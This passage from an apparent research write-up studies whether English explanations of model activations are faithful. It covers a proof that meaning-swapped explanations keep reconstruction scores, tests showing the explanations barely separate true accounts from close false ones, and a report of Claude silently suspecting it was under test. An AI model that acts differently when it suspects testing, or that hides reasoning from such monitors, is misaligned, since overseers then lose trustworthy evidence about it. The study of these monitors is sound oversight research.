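The same argument works for any relabelling that gives each text its own replacement. Let z be the original explanation, σ the relabelling, σ⁻¹ the step that undoes it, and AR the original reconstructor. The new verbaliser writes σ(z), and the new reconstructor undoes the relabelling before it continues, so the result is

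AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z).

Every score that depends only on activations and their reconstructions therefore stays the same.

Denamganaï also proves that relabelling the text has the same effect on a reader's success as changing how the reader interprets the original text. Success depends on whether the reader's interpretation matches the pair's convention, so someone who knew about the swap would be right again. If Lewis's sexton and Revere had reversed their lantern code, a bystander who knew only the original code would have expected the British by the wrong route.

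Rewording an explanation may not reveal such a swap. "Fix a JavaScript function" might become "repair some JavaScript code", which keeps the swapped word, "JavaScript", so the reconstructor can still undo the swap. Editing experiments are better evidence that words have kept their English meaning, because they connect the words to what the model does. If the pair had swapped "mouse" and "cat", putting "mouse" into the explanation should have pushed Claude towards "cat".

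The proof shows that misleading explanations are compatible with any reconstruction score, but not that training produces them. Starting from English summaries makes a complete swap unlikely. The proof also leaves open whether reconstruction and readability go together in practice. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner in which they did not. Zhang and Turner prepared one pair with plausible explanations and another with implausible ones. After training, the reconstruction scores were 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first pair's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's.

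### Telling a true account from a close false one

People who oversee an AI system often need to decide whether a claim about it is true. Denamganaï points out that training never prepares explanations for this use, because the reconstructor does not have to choose between accounts. As the experiments with distractors showed, agents need to express a distinction only when their task requires it.

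The tests used existing natural language autoencoders for two models, with 96 conversations between people and chatbots for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as its topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions, each with one or two changed claims. If the user wanted help with a Python function, a false version might mention JavaScript. Readers ranked the accounts using either the full transcript, the activation near the end of the conversation, or the English explanation of that activation.

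A reader's score is the share of false accounts that it ranks below the true one. A false account can sometimes give itself away by odd wording, so Denamganaï also scored each reader with evidence from the wrong conversation. The gain is the part of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

gain = (score − score with wrong evidence) / (1 − score with wrong evidence).

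A language model reading Qwen's explanations scored 0.615 with the right explanation and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 12%.

In an easier test, the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, so a reader only had to identify the conversation. The table gives the gains for Qwen.

| Reader | Evidence | Identifying the conversation | Rejecting false versions | Rejecting them, true account reworded |
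|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | transcript | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model | explanation | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's reconstructor | explanation | 58.4% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen's reconstructor | activation | 60.2% | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Simple statistical model | activation | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The reconstructor served as the reader. It converted each account into numbers and compared them with the activation or with the converted explanation. Its gain nearly vanished when Denamganaï reworded the true account, so the gain seems to have depended more on the wording than on the claims. The gains of 2% to 5% in the last column are indistinguishable from zero.

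The results for Gemma were similar, though a language model gained about 25% from Gemma's explanations, twice as much as from Qwen's. For both models, a reader of the transcript gained between 92% and 100%.

The comparison favored the transcript, because Denamganaï kept only false accounts that a model given the transcript had rejected. This selection does not explain the whole gap. A much smaller model, which only judged whether one text implied another, gained 63% from the transcript and no significant amount from the explanations.

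The explanations may not fully account for this result, however. The statistical model, which read the activation directly, also recovered few of the details, so some of them may be missing from the activation or hard to extract. The test also concentrated on specific claims, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to distrust. It used only one explanation per conversation, so readers could not look for claims that recur. The test does show that identifying the right conversation from an explanation is poor evidence that its details are accurate, since a rough summary is enough to tell a conversation about programming from one about cooking without showing whether the language was Python or JavaScript.

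Two other ways of turning activations into text did no better. A language model gained 19% from the answers of an "activation oracle", a model trained to answer questions about activations. The language model gained at most 7% from the "logit lens", which lists the words an activation most directly suggests.

### Did the pairs have a private language?

A verbaliser and reconstructor that train together might develop conventions that work only between the two of them. To test this, Denamganaï gave each model's explanations to the other model's reconstructor, which had never trained with the verbaliser that produced them.

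For Qwen, the outside reconstructor rejected false accounts about as well as the original partner did. For Gemma, the original partner gained 12 percentage points more than the outsider when the true account kept its original wording, which suggests that the Gemma pair shared some private conventions. When Denamganaï reworded the true account, the outsider did better, which remains unexplained. Private conventions do not explain the main failure, because even the original partners, which would share any such conventions, could barely separate true accounts from false ones.

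Denamganaï also tested how much the Qwen pair depended on exact wording by having another model reword 60 explanations. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2% of the way towards the one produced from an unrelated explanation. Shuffling the words moved it 15% of the way. Denamganaï concludes that the pair's conventions concern word order more than word choice. But word order carries meaning in ordinary English too, as in "a tree smashed into a car", so the effect of shuffling is weak evidence of a private convention. About 5% of the rewordings moved the reconstruction more than 25% of the way, although they appeared to keep the meaning, and a person could not have predicted which ones would.

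### Facts that the transcript does not settle

Nobody needs to read an activation to answer a question that the transcript already answers. Explanations would be more valuable for facts about how a model reached its answer. Denamganaï tested one such fact with multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D.

Sometimes the model changed its answer to match the hint, and sometimes the hint named the answer the model would have given anyway. The transcripts look alike because both contain a hint and the matching answer, but running the question without the hint shows which case it is.

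A simple classifier trained on Qwen's activations ranked the two kinds of case correctly in about 73% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. For Gemma the figure was 87% on one set of questions and 76% on another. The activations therefore contained some of the information. The explanations of those activations, taken just before the answer, never mentioned a hint, and no reader of them gained more than 8%. When Denamganaï took Qwen's explanations from the end of the hint instead, they echoed the hint whether or not it later changed the answer.

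Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success detecting whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They read explanations at 50 points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of safety and ability tests. In seven of those ten, Claude never voiced such a suspicion. The method flagged only two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and both were about designing tests. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic lowered the share of transcripts flagged or left it unchanged.

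These results show that the explanations change in the expected direction, but they do not show that any particular explanation is correct, because nobody can observe what Claude believed. The task was also easier to pass than Denamganaï's. A general theme at any of 50 points was enough, whereas the hint test used a single point and required identifying what had caused a particular answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using explanations to generate hypotheses and then checking them by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and its explanations kept referring to Russian long before the answer began. These references led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Denamganaï proposes that training also reward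 explanations that help a reader reject false accounts that are close to the true one.
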